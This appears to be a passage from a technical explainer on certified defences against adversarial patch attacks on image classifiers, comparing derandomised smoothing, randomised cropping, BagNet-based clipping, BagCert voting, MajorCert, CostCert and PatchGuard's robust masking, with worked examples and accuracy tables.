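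The other loss comes from the condition p_c(x) > 0.5 + q, which assumes that every vote not cast for the winner goes to a single rival. The sampled method assumes this so that it has to estimate only one probability. Exact counting gives the total for each class, so the defender can compare the winner with the actual runner-up. In the earlier example, the winner has 20 votes and three rivals have 4 each. This passes the exact test but fails the sampled one, because 20 votes are only 62.5% of the total.

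The results at different widths fit this explanation. With columns 1 pixel wide, exact counting raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.2% to 50.9%. With columns 11 pixels wide, it rose only from 43.3% to 45.9%. A very narrow strip gives the network little information, so the wrong votes probably spread over more classes, and assuming a single rival lowers certified accuracy most when they do.

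A sampled method could avoid the assumption by bounding each class separately. Some versions of randomised smoothing do this, but Levine and Feizi object that the error grows with the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 the growth would be mild. With 10,000 samples, ten bounds that jointly hold with 95% confidence would each have a margin of at most 1.3 points, less than half a column's vote, so such a method would probably have recovered most of the 7 points. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the margin would be up to about 2 points, or six of the 299 columns.

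Abstaining helps only when the test compares the votes for each class. In the earlier MNIST example, the exact test certified the image once its blank bands abstained. The single-rival condition would count those abstentions as votes for another digit and fail to certify the image, because the winner has 18 of 28 votes, or 64%, and needs over 71%. The threshold's gain of 31 points on MNIST therefore depends on having a count for every class, though exact counting is not the only way to get one.

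Exact counting also takes much less compute when there are few ablations. Column smoothing on CIFAR-10 takes 32 forward passes (runs of the network on one input), compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for randomised ablation. The sampled column test drew 11,000 times from only 32 columns, so it picked each one more than 300 times on average. On ImageNet, the 299 passes for one image took 2.5 GPU-seconds. At the same speed, 10,000 passes would take about 83.

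Levine and Feizi can get exact probabilities for any network, because a patch leaves so few relevant ablations that the defender can run the network on all of them. They contrast this with work from the same period by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who removed the sampling from a smoothing defence against altered training labels. That result applied directly only to linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the probabilities.

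### What a sampled certificate promises

Levine and Feizi computed their sampled certificates at 95% confidence, so an image that does not meet the condition still has a chance of at most 5% of being certified. This error mainly affects images close to the boundary, so the share of false certificates in a test set is probably well below 5%, but nobody can tell which certificates are false. Exact certificates avoid this problem because they do not depend on sampling.

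With the same 10,000 samples, lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% would widen the margin in the example above only from 0.7 to 1.3 points. A defender who can run that many samples can therefore make false certificates very rare.

The guarantee also requires the attacker to choose the patch without knowing which samples the defender will draw. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this condition for Gaussian smoothing. Their attacker knows the architecture and all the weights but not the random seed, and the defender draws new noise for each query. An attacker who could predict a small sample of ablations could place the patch where it touched the most of them. An exact count uses every ablation, so the defender has no sample to keep secret.

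### Randomised cropping

Randomness also has a place in a defence designed specifically for patches. In 2021, Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, in *Certified robustness against adversarial patch attacks via randomized cropping*, proposed classifying random crops of the image and returning the majority label. The engineering company Bosch had filed a patent application for the idea in September 2020. The patent, by Lin, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Systems and methods with robust classifiers that defend against patch attacks*, describes these steps:

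1. Pick random locations at which a crop is feasible.
2. Cut out one region of the image at each location.
3. Classify each crop separately.
4. Return the label that the majority of crops received.

A crop is much like a block in block smoothing, except that the network receives only the cut-out region instead of a full-size image with the rest hidden. Lin and colleagues derive their certificate from the limit on how many pixels a patch can influence. The reasoning for blocks shows how such a limit leads to a guarantee, and why the guarantee is probabilistic.

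Suppose a defender draws 100 random 8×8 crops of a 32×32 image, choosing uniformly from the 25 × 25 = 625 positions that lie wholly inside it. A 5×5 patch near the centre overlaps 12 × 12 = 144 of these positions, or 23%. On average, 23 of the crops will contain part of the patch, but the number varies from draw to draw, and the chance that it reaches 36 is about 0.2%. A winning class that leads by at least 71 votes on the clean image would therefore survive a patch in that position with a probability of about 99.8%, although in principle all 100 crops could overlap the patch.

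Without wrap-around, the chance that a crop overlaps the patch depends on where the patch is. A patch in the corner overlaps only 25 of the 625 crop positions, or 4%. Crops overlap a patch in the centre more often than they would in block smoothing, where wrap-around makes the chance the same everywhere, at 14% for an 8×8 block. For 12×12 blocks, the best size on CIFAR-10, the chance is 25% with wrap-around. For uniformly drawn crops of that size, it is 58% in the centre, which is too high for any certificate based on the overlap count, so the crops have to be smaller.

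The certificate is probabilistic because the defender draws new crop locations for each image. If the defender instead drew the locations once and used them for every image, the certificate would be exact. The affected count would be the largest number of crops that a patch in any one position overlaps.

Lin and colleagues claim that cropping improved on the state of the art for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in both certified accuracy and inference time. Later assessments are less favourable. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 17 defences, rates cropping low for robustness, low for clean performance and large for computing overhead, the same ratings it gives column smoothing. The scale is coarse enough to hide an improvement of several points or a severalfold difference in speed, so the ratings don't rule out a gain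 over column smoothing. But the survey also gives PatchGuard, which came out five months before the cropping paper first appeared, a higher rating for robustness and a low overhead. Two of the survey's authors had worked on PatchGuard, though its lower overhead is easy to explain, since it can run the network once per image instead of once per crop. *adv patch paper list* (2021), a bibliography of the field, describes cropping as offering "only probabilistic certified robustness".

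Cropping has a more distinctive advantage when the patch changes shape. A sticker in a real scene rarely faces the camera squarely, so it appears rotated, stretched or slanted in the image. Lin and colleagues report that their cropping method is particularly effective when the certificate has to allow for these changes, known as affine transformations.

A likely reason is that a square region limits the patch in both directions, while a column limits it in only one. The 5×5 patch touches 25% of the votes with either columns 4 pixels wide or 12×12 blocks with wrap-around. If it becomes 12 pixels wide and 2 pixels high, which covers almost the same area, it touches 12 + 4 − 1 = 15 of the 32 column votes (47%) instead of 8, and the winner needs a lead of 30. With blocks, it touches 23 × 13 = 299 of the 1,024 votes (29%) instead of 256. The advantage of columns on square patches may therefore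 not hold if the attacker can choose the shape.

### Where randomness still helps

Randomised ablation is a weak defence against patches because its certificate also covers many other attacks. A 32×32 image has 784 positions for a 5×5 patch, but almost 10^50 different sets of 25 pixels. For 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images, the sparse certificate covers an attacker who can choose any of those sets and give the pixels any colours.

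The column certificate gives no protection against changes scattered across the image. With columns 4 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image, an attacker needs only eight pixels, one in every fourth column, to reach all 32 ablations. Nine well-placed pixels reach every 12×12 block. Using columns or blocks keeps a patch out of most ablations, but it also limits the guarantee to changes that are close together. A defender who expects dirt on a lens or many tiny stickers would get more from randomised ablation, as long as the total number of changed pixels is small.

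Sampling is also the only practical choice when there are too many ablations to list. Levine and Feizi's best randomised ablation model for general sparse attacks on MNIST kept 45 of 784 pixels, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10^73 ways. An estimate's accuracy depends on the number of samples, not the number of possibilities, so 10,000 samples are as informative here as they are for 32 columns.

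Sampling saves time in some less extreme cases. The arrangement with four visible blocks on MNIST had 211,876 ablations, and sampling 10,000 of them would take about one twentieth of the computation. Moving a block to every position on a 299×299 image takes 89,401 passes, about nine times as many as a sample of 10,000. Using a fixed grid of widely spaced positions also reduces the computation, and it keeps the certificate exact. Salman and colleagues made blocks practical on ImageNet this way.

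Sampled certificates still required a lot of computation in late 2026. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a Gaussian smoothing result with a radius of only 0.14 that took 2,000 forward passes per ImageNet image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. That is almost seven times the 299 passes that column smoothing needs, one per column.

Weakening the guarantee reduces the number of passes through the network. A quick test decides after a single pass whether to approve an image, and might simply check whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved despite an attack having changed their label. The total falls from 2,000 passes to 51, most of them for choosing the label, and the share of approved images falls from 70.1% to 56.1%. Running the full certificate on images that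 the quick test doesn't approve raises the share to 72.4%, but also raises the average to 829 passes.

The 5% limit applies only to the average over many inputs, so it is a weaker guarantee than the 95% confidence of an ordinary sampled certificate, which holds for each image separately. Like column smoothing, Hu and colleagues' method gives deterministic certificates without sampling, but it has to constrain every layer so that small changes to the image cannot grow as they pass through the network.

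## How can one network score every region, and how are the scores combined safely?

Column smoothing runs a network once for every band of the image, or 299 times for an ImageNet photograph. A network with small receptive fields needs only one run on the whole image, and each of its output values depends on only a small square of pixels. The outputs therefore form a region score map, a grid with one score per class for each square. How the defence adds up the scores determines whether the map can support a certificate.

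### A network that scores small squares

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network of this kind, BagNet, to make image classification easier to explain. They replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution combines only the values already computed at one position. Its window size k in the receptive field formula is 1, so it adds k − 1 = 0 to the width. The network can therefore stay deep while its receptive field shrinks from 483 pixels to 33 (BagNet-33), 17 (BagNet-17) or 9 (BagNet-9), depending on how many 3×3 convolutions remain.

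For each square, BagNet computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. The network then averages each class's scores over the grid and picks the class with the highest average. An ordinary ResNet averages the features first and then classifies the average. Both steps are linear, so the order does not change the result, but scoring first produces the score map required for certification.

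The average ignores where each piece of evidence came from. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Even so, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of ImageNet images with 17×17 squares and 87.6% with 33×33 squares. Xiang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring class was correct for 56.5% of images with BagNet-17 and 76.1% with ResNet-50. Some of BagNet's success comes from clues that are not part of the object. It often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

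One pass through BagNet can take longer than one through ResNet-50 because BagNet shrinks the image less between layers and so has more positions to process. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for BagNet and 570 for ResNet-50, in batches of 64. Xiang and colleagues measured nearly equal times, 12.1 milliseconds per image for BagNet-17 and 11.8 for ResNet-50. Column smoothing took 388 milliseconds on the same hardware.

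### Which scores a patch can touch

Suppose the squares are r pixels wide and a new one starts every s pixels, where s is the stride. Along one axis, a patch m pixels wide overlaps a square if the square starts at any of m + r − 1 consecutive positions, by the same argument as for bands. Only every s-th position is the start of a square, so the patch touches at most (m + r − 1)/s of them, rounded up. For a square patch, the affected count is

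Δ = ⌈(m + r − 1)/s⌉²,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a stride of 1, this is the formula for block smoothing, with the receptive field in place of the block width.

BagNet's stride is 8 pixels, so BagNet-17 produces 26 × 26 = 676 scores per class on a 224×224 image. A 32×32 patch, which covers about 2% of the image, can affect at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them. The table compares the three versions. The counts follow from the formula, and the accuracies are Xiang and colleagues' results without any defence on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

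| Network | Scores per class | Scores a 32×32 patch can touch | Clean accuracy on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 729 | 25 (3.4%) | 92.5% |
| BagNet-17 | 676 | 36 (5.3%) | 95.9% |
| BagNet-33 | 576 | 64 (11.1%) | 97.2% |

Widening the squares from 9 to 33 pixels raises clean accuracy by about 5 points, but it also more than triples the share of scores that the patch can affect. ResNet-50 had 99.6% clean accuracy, but a patch can affect most or all of its scores.

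### Why averaging is unsafe

A patch that affects only a few region scores can still change which class has the highest average. Suppose the true class leads by 2 points at each of the 640 BagNet-17 positions that the patch cannot touch, for a total lead of 1,280. If the patch can make a wrong class lead by 1,300 at a single position, the wrong class wins. An ordinary network's scores have no upper limit, so keeping the number of affected positions small does not rule this out.

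In practice, attacks exploit large scores. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNette with patches covering 3% of the pixels, then classified each image separately from the scores at each position. The true class still had the highest score at 43.6% of positions, but the averaged scores gave the wrong answer for 99.1% of the images. Extremely large scores for the wrong class, produced by the patches, outweighed many moderate scores for the right one. A vote among the positions would probably have classified some of these images correctly.

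### Clipping the scores

Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020, Clipped BagNet, which limits how much any one position can contribute. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defence replaces each local score u with

tanh(0.05u − 1)

before adding the scores up. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve whose values always lie between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 20 becomes 0, and a score of 60 becomes 0.96. A score of 1,000 becomes almost exactly 1, so it counts for hardly more than a score of 60.

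At each position the patch touches, the clipped scores can be at worst −1 for the winning class and 1 for a rival, which puts the rival 2 ahead. Over Δ touched positions, the rival can therefore lead by at most 2Δ. The defence adds up the clipped scores at the untouched positions and certifies the image if the winner leads every rival there by more than 2Δ. For BagNet-17 and a 32×32 patch, the lead must exceed 72.

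This requirement differs from the 2Δ in derandomised smoothing, which applies to the lead over all positions, including those the patch touches. Clipped scores also have a range of 2, compared with 1 for votes.

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Clipped BagNet certified few images. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the pixels, it had 49.5% clean accuracy and 7.1% certified accuracy, compared with 44.4% and 14.0% for column smoothing. On CIFAR-10, with 5×5 patches, it had 84.2% clean accuracy and 9.3% certified accuracy.

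One reason may be the shape of the clipping function. If the true class scores 10 at some position and a rival scores 0, the lead after clipping is only 0.30. A patch can lower the total lead by 2 at each position it touches, which cancels the lead from almost seven untouched positions like this one. The true class must score much higher than 10 to approach the maximum lead.

The network's training is another likely reason. Clipped BagNet uses conventional training, which lets scores grow without limit, and Xiang and colleagues found that networks trained this way come to depend on large scores. When they restricted scores to the range from 0 to 5, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 85.4% to 64.5% for BagNet-17, but only from 97.0% to 93.9% for ResNet-50. Their explanation is that most small squares of a CIFAR-10 image contain too little information to classify, so the few that do identify the object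 need very high scores to outweigh the rest, and clipping caps those scores.

### Replacing scores with votes

In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) trained a network with the limit already in place. Their defence, BagCert, ends with a step function that turns scores of 0 or more into 1 and negative scores into 0. Each region votes yes or no on each class separately, so it can vote for several classes or none, like an ablation under the threshold rule in derandomised smoothing. Levine and Feizi had to choose their threshold after training, whereas BagCert's is fixed at 0 and the network learns scores to suit it.

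Earlier results suggested that votes of this type could work. Brendel and Bethge replaced each of BagNet-33's scores with 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy was within 3 to 4% of the normal result. Allowing each region only one vote reduces accuracy more. When Xiang and colleagues tried this with BagNet-17 in their own defence, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.5%, compared with 83.9% using the scores. A small square of brown fur may fit a dog, a horse and a deer equally well, and a single vote forces an arbitrary choice between them.

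Metzen and Yatsura tested this directly by training BagCert five times with each of three final layers:

- With the step function, all five runs reached high clean and certified accuracy.
- With a softmax, which makes each region's scores add up to 1, all five runs converged, but to lower accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura blame the fixed total, which they consider too restrictive for small and ambiguous regions.
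- With a sigmoid, a smooth version of the step function, one run nearly matched the step function and the other four collapsed to chance level.

For CIFAR-10, BagCert uses a residual network with a stride of 1 throughout, so it has one region for each of the 1,024 pixels. The best version keeps only three 3×3 convolutions, which makes its receptive fields 7 pixels wide. A 5×5 patch can therefore touch 121 regions, whereas with 12×12 block smoothing it touches 256 of 1,024 votes. BagCert needs a much smaller lead to certify a prediction, but each of its votes depends on 49 pixels instead of 144.

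### Three conditions for a certificate

Metzen and Yatsura derived three conditions, each sufficient to certify an image. Let v_c(i, j) be the vote, 0 or 1, that the region at grid position (i, j) gives class c, and let t be the true class. For a patch at location l, let R(l) be the set of regions whose receptive fields overlap the patch, and |R(l)| the number of regions in that set. The affected count Δ is the largest |R(l)| over all patch locations.

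**The general condition.** This condition works with any aggregation g that is monotone, which means that extra votes for a class can never lower that class's total. For each patch location, the defence builds a worst-case map. Outside R(l), the map keeps the votes on the clean image. Inside R(l), it sets every vote for the true class to 0 and every vote for any other class to 1. The image is certified if, for every patch location l and every rival c,

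g_t(worst-case map) > g_c(worst-case map).

The proof compares this map with the votes after a real attack. The two are the same outside R(l), because the patch cannot change those votes. Inside R(l), the worst-case map sets every vote for t to 0, the minimum, and every vote for c to 1, the maximum, so a real attack cannot make the votes for t lower or the votes for c higher. Since g is monotone, the same is true of the totals. If t wins in the worst case, it therefore wins after every attack. The check takes one pass through the network, followed by one aggregation for each patch location.

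**The position-aware condition.** If the aggregation simply adds up the votes, the check becomes simpler. Define the score difference

d_c(i, j) = v_t(i, j) − v_c(i, j),

which is 1 if the region votes for t but not c, −1 if it votes for c but not t, and 0 if it votes for both or neither. In the worst-case map, every region in R(l) has a difference of −1, so together they subtract |R(l)| from the lead of t over c. The true class still wins if, for every l and c,

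sum of d_c(i, j) over the regions outside R(l) > |R(l)|.

**The count-only condition.** Checking every location can take too long if there are very many and the touched regions have irregular shapes. In that case, the defence can ignore where the votes are and require, for every c,

sum of d_c(i, j) over all regions > 2Δ.

No difference exceeds 1, so the regions in R(l) contribute at most Δ to the total. If the total is more than 2Δ, the regions outside R(l) contribute more than Δ, which satisfies the position-aware condition. The count-only condition is the rule from derandomised smoothing, in the strict form that rules out ties.

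Moving the touched regions to the other side of the inequality shows how the two conditions differ. The position-aware condition is the same as requiring

sum of d_c(i, j) over all regions > sum of (1 + d_c(i, j)) over the regions in R(l).

Each touched region therefore raises the required lead by 2 if it votes for t but not c, by 1 if it votes for both or neither, and by 0 if it votes for c but not t. The count-only condition adds 2 for every region the patch could touch, whatever its vote. The position-aware condition helps most when every possible patch location touches some regions that are undecided or wrong.

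### Checking every location quickly

A rectangular patch touches a rectangular block of regions in a convolutional network, and this allows a shortcut from computer graphics, the summed-area table. For each rival c, let T(i, j) be the sum of all differences in rows 1 to i and columns 1 to j. The sum over the rectangle from row a to row b and from column e to column f is then

T(b, f) − T(a − 1, f) − T(b, e − 1) + T(a − 1, e − 1),

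with T equal to 0 wherever an index is 0. The first term covers everything above and to the left of the rectangle's bottom-right corner. The next two remove the parts above the rectangle and to its left, and the last restores the corner that both of them removed.

Summing a rectangle takes three additions or subtractions, whatever its size. On CIFAR-10, adding up 121 differences directly for each of 784 patch locations and nine rival classes would take about 850,000 additions, while building the nine tables and looking up all the rectangles takes about 40,000. Both totals are small compared with a pass through the network, which is consistent with Metzen and Yatsura's observation that the position-aware condition added no noticeable time.

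### An example with repeated votes

Suppose the votes along a row of regions repeat the pattern true, true, false, where every "false" is a vote for the same wrong class. A patch can touch any three neighbouring votes, so Δ = 3. After n repeats, the true class has 2n votes and the wrong class has n, so the true class leads by n.

The count-only condition requires a lead of more than 2Δ = 6, so it needs seven repeats, or 21 votes. It allows for a patch that changes three true votes, but no three neighbouring votes in this row are all true. Any three neighbours contain two true votes and one false one, so together they add 1 to the lead. With n repeats, the lead outside the patch is therefore n − 1. The position-aware condition requires n − 1 > 3, so five repeats, or 15 votes, are enough.

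| Repeats | True and false votes | Count-only: lead must exceed 6 | True and false votes after the worst attack | Position-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 and 4 | 4, fails | 6 and 6 | fails |
| 5 | 10 and 5 | 5, fails | 8 and 7 | passes |
| 6 | 12 and 6 | 6, fails | 10 and 8 | passes |
| 7 | 14 and 7 | 7, passes | 12 and 9 | passes |

With five or six repeats, no patch can change the answer, but the count-only condition cannot prove this. Xiang and colleagues use a similar row that ends after two true votes, with eight true votes and three false ones in total. The lead of 5 is too small for the count-only condition, but the true votes still win 6 to 5 under the worst patch.

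Apart from ties, no check that uses only the votes could certify more images than the position-aware condition, because the votes do not rule out the worst case. However, a real patch may be unable to produce that case. Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own models, choosing for each image the location and wrong class that looked most dangerous under the position-aware condition. The patches usually reversed the votes near the middle of R(l) but were much less successful near its edge, where only a few pixels of each receptive field belong to the patch. Slightly larger receptive fields did better under this attack than in certified accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that interval bounds, the method in Chiang and colleagues' first certified defence, could show which votes a patch cannot reverse.

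### Training for the certificate

Derandomised smoothing trains its base classifier on one ablation at a time, because running every ablation at each training step would take too long. The training therefore improves individual votes without using the vote total. BagCert computes all its votes in one pass, so its training can directly increase the vote lead that the certificate depends on.

Let D be the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The count-only condition certifies the image if D > 2Δ. For one patch size, a natural loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) would be 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Training on this loss would tie the network to that patch size, so Metzen and Yatsura average the loss over many sizes, treating Δ as uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum A.

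For a lead D between 0 and 2A, the condition holds when Δ is below D/2, which is a fraction D/(2A) of the range. The average loss is therefore

L = 1 − min(D, 2A)/(2A).

It falls steadily as the lead grows and reaches 0 at D = 2A. The minimum stops training from rewarding leads larger than any certificate would need. For a misclassified image, D is negative. The true average would stay at 1 however far behind the true class was, but the formula keeps rising as D falls, so training still pushes such images towards the right answer.

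If N is the number of regions, dropping the constant and rescaling gives the loss that Metzen and Yatsura use,

−min(D/N, M), where M = 2A/N.

Losses of this form, which reward a lead up to a target M, are called margin losses. BagCert's best CIFAR-10 model has M = 0.5, which corresponds to A = 256 regions, the 16×16 block that a 10×10 patch touches with 7-pixel receptive fields. Smaller values of M generally gave higher clean accuracy. The loss is based on the count-only condition, so training ignores where the wrong votes are, even though the final certificates use the position-aware condition.

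The step function creates a problem for this training. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change would affect the loss. A small change in a score almost never moves it across 0, so the vote stays the same and the gradient is zero. Metzen and Yatsura use a workaround known as a straight-through gradient. When the network computes its votes, it uses the real step function, so the loss depends on the same 0/1 votes as the certificate. When the training algorithm works backwards to find the gradient, it uses the slope of the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead, which is

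σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

This slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and less than 0.01 at z = ±5. Training therefore mainly adjusts scores close to the threshold, where a modest change can reverse the vote.

On datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet, training also tended to settle early on a network whose votes were almost the same for every region and every class. To prevent this, Metzen and Yatsura added a one-hot penalty to the loss. The penalty is the second-highest S_c minus the highest, where S_c is the share of regions that vote for class c. It is 0, its worst value, when the top two classes are tied, and −1 when every region votes for one class and no region votes for any other. The penalty does not use the correct label, so by itself it would reward a clear lead for a wrong class. The margin loss determines which class should lead. Metzen and Yatsura gave the two terms equal weight on ImageNet and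 left out the penalty on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy and speed

On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, BagCert with 7-pixel receptive fields and M = 0.5 reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy. Levine and Feizi had reported 83.8% and 57.6% for column smoothing. The position-aware condition added about 3 points to BagCert's certified accuracy without changing the network or its predictions. Under the count-only condition, BagCert's clean and certified accuracy were close to block smoothing's. Metzen and Yatsura found this surprising because the networks and training differ so much, and suggested that both methods may be near the best results possible under that condition. The similar results are only weak evidence of a limit, since a better classifier would win more votes under either method.

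The same CIFAR-10 model worked for a range of patch sizes without retraining and still certified a useful share of images against 10×10 patches. It also handled long, thin patches, which defeat column smoothing.

Metzen and Yatsura report that BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43.2 seconds on one GPU, compared with 788 seconds for block smoothing. The exact figure for their best model is unclear. The slides for their conference talk, *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Yatsura and Metzen, 2021), list 40.6 seconds for a receptive field of 7 pixels and 43.2 seconds for 9 pixels. In either case, BagCert is 18 to 19 times as fast as block smoothing.

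Column smoothing was faster still, at 28 seconds, even though it needs 32 passes per image. Its ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters and shrinks the image between layers, while BagCert's networks have several times as many parameters and process all 1,024 positions in every layer. A single pass is therefore clearly faster than 1,024 passes, but not necessarily faster than 32.

The advantage grows with image size, because column smoothing needs more columns for a wider image. BagCert certified the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about 7 minutes, or roughly 8 milliseconds each. Levine and Feizi reported 2.5 GPU-seconds per image for column smoothing, about 300 times as long, although different hardware may explain part of the gap.

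For ImageNet, BagCert used 17-pixel receptive fields and an overall stride of 4, which gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions. A 32×32 patch can touch 144 of them. Certified accuracy was 18.9% with the count-only condition and 22.9% with the position-aware one. Column smoothing had reached 13.9% against patches covering nearly the same share of the image. Xiang and colleagues report 26.0% for robust masking, which discards the most suspicious scores before adding up the rest.

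### Later refinements of the vote check

The position-aware condition leaves little room for improvement when a single set of votes is simply summed. Later methods instead combine several sets of votes or provide a weaker guarantee.

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) combines three smoothing classifiers in a defence called MajorCert. One votes over rows, one over columns and one over blocks, and MajorCert returns the majority label. A simple certificate would require at least two of the three to certify the same label on their own, which is stricter than necessary because a patch can be in only one place at a time.

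Suppose all three classifiers return "cat". A patch near the left edge could change the column classifier's answer, and a patch near the centre could change the block classifier's, but no patch could change the row classifier's. Only the row classifier is certified on its own, so the easy test fails. But wherever the patch is, at least two classifiers still return "cat", so the final answer cannot change.

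MajorCert detects such cases by checking each patch location separately:

1. For each classifier, it uses the votes that the patch cannot touch to find every label that the classifier might return.
2. It lists every combination of one possible label from each classifier.
3. It checks that the original answer wins in every combination.

If the check succeeds at every location, the image has a certificate, because the labels the classifiers return after an attack must be one of the combinations on the list.

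The gain on CIFAR-10 was mostly in clean accuracy. For the comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran derandomised smoothing themselves, using the settings that gave PatchGuard its highest certified accuracy when they applied it to the same classifiers.

| Patch | MajorCert: clean | MajorCert: certified | Derandomised smoothing: clean | Derandomised smoothing: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 88.1% | 71.1% | 86.6% | 69.6% |
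| 5×5 | 88.1% | 57.8% | 84.2% | 57.1% |

Zhou and colleagues report that MajorCert improved certified accuracy 11 times as much as PatchGuard did. But PatchGuard's average improvement in their tests was only 0.1 points, so the ratio makes a 1.1-point gain look much larger than it is. MajorCert also needs 1,088 passes per image, one for each of 32 row, 32 column and 1,024 block ablations. BagCert's certified accuracy of 60% against 5×5 patches is higher and takes a single pass, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare MajorCert with it.

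CostCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies to systems that show several likely labels, such as a shopping app that suggests products from a photograph. It guarantees that the true label stays among the top k. Earlier checks compare the true label with each rival separately, each time assuming that the rival receives all the votes the patch can change. That is correct for k = 1, because only one rival has to overtake the true label. For larger k, the attacker has to divide the same votes among several rivals to push the true label out of the top k.

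In Zhou and colleagues' example, 17 ablations give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and a patch can touch three of the ablations. If it touches three that voted for "panda", the untouched votes are 6, 4 and 4. If each rival is compared with "panda" separately, "dog" and "cat" could each reach 7, so the only guarantee is that "panda" is in the top three, which is always true with three labels. But the attacker controls only three votes and would need four to bring both rivals level with "panda", so "panda" must stay in the top two.

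CostCert calculates this minimum number of extra votes for each patch location and certifies the image if it exceeds Δ at every location. It finds the minimum by choosing the rivals already closest to the true label, instead of trying every way of dividing the votes. For k = 1, its test reduces to the position-aware condition. The benefit grows with k and with patch size. On ImageNet, PatchGuard gave no image a useful guarantee against patches 96 pixels wide, while CostCert's certified accuracy for the top k labels reached up to 57.3%.

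## Does discarding the most suspicious region work better than counting votes?

Voting limits a patch's influence by capping what each region can contribute. PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues' defence, leaves high scores uncapped and deletes the part of the region score map where they are concentrated. They call this aggregation rule robust masking. A patch that touches 36 of 676 regions can overturn a clear lead only by producing very large scores in those regions, and very large scores clustered in a small area are easy to find.

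### How robust masking classifies an image

The defence handles each class separately:

1. Set the class's negative scores to zero. The remaining scores are the evidence for that class.
2. Slide a square window over the map and find the position where it contains the most evidence.
3. If that window holds more than a share T of the class's total evidence, delete everything inside it.
4. Add up the evidence that is left.

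The defence predicts the class with the largest remaining total. By default T is 0, so the defence deletes a window for every class on every image, attacked or not.

For patch width m, receptive field r and stride s, the window is ⌈(m + r − 1)/s⌉ positions wide, so it can cover every position that one patch can affect. For BagNet-17 and a 32×32 patch, it measures 6×6.

Without step 1, an attacker could push the true class's scores far below zero, and deleting high scores would not undo this. Negative scores matter little on clean images. Setting them to zero lowered the accuracy of an undefended BagNet-17 on ImageNette only from 95.9% to 95.5%.

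Robust masking doesn't need to cap high scores. If a patch creates a very high score, the method deletes the window that contains it, so the wrong class keeps only the evidence it has elsewhere. The attacker can avoid deletion by using smaller scores, but these add little to the wrong class's total.

### Why a wrong class cannot gain

Take one wrong class and one patch location, and let P be the window of positions that the patch can touch. Let t be the class's evidence outside P, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence that the attacker creates inside P. If the deleted window contains evidence d, the class's final score is t + e − d. Xiang and colleagues distinguish four cases:

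- **The defence deletes exactly P.** Then d = e, and the score is t.
- **It deletes a window that does not overlap P.** The defence chose that window over P, so d is at least e, and the score is at most t.
- **It deletes a window that partly overlaps P.** Again d is at least e. Some of the attacker's evidence survives, but the defence has deleted at least as much clean evidence, so the score is still at most t.
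- **It deletes nothing.** This requires e/(t + e) ≤ T, which means e is at most tT/(1 − T). The score t + e is then at most t/(1 − T).

The upper bound is therefore t/(1 − T). With T = 0 it is simply t, however large the attacker's scores are.

### What the true class can lose

The true class can lose the evidence in two windows. The attacker sets the true class's evidence inside P to zero, and the defence then deletes the window with the most remaining evidence for that class. The true class's lowest possible score is t − d, where t is now its evidence outside P and d is its evidence in the deleted window.

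With T = 0, no other attack does more harm. The final score is the smallest total left after deleting any one window, and adding evidence for the true class cannot lower the total for any choice of window.

To certify an image, the defender compares the true class's lower bound with every wrong class's upper bound at each possible position of P. The image gets no certificate if a wrong class could score higher at any position. A 26×26 map has 441 positions for a 6×6 window, and checking them requires no further runs of the network. The published algorithm also certifies an image when the bounds tie, which is safe only if the classifier breaks ties in favour of the true class. Ties are common with votes, so the comparisons below require the true class's lower bound to be strictly higher.

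The lower bound can be too high when T is above zero. It is calculated as if the attacker removes evidence for the true class, but adding evidence can reduce the score more. Suppose T = 0.5, the window is three positions wide, and the true class has one unit of evidence at each of nine positions outside P. The strongest window holds a third of the total, which is below T, so the algorithm subtracts nothing and gives a lower bound of 9. If the patch adds 100 units at the edge of P, a window covering that position and two clean neighbours holds 102 of the 109 units. The defence deletes that window, which leaves a score of 7. Always subtracting the strongest window would correct the bound, and the default setting already does so.

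### Why deleting a window every time works best

The defence deletes part of every clean image, which might seem wasteful. Xiang and colleagues tested higher thresholds on ImageNette, with BagNet-17 and patches covering 2% of the pixels.

| Threshold T | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean images with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
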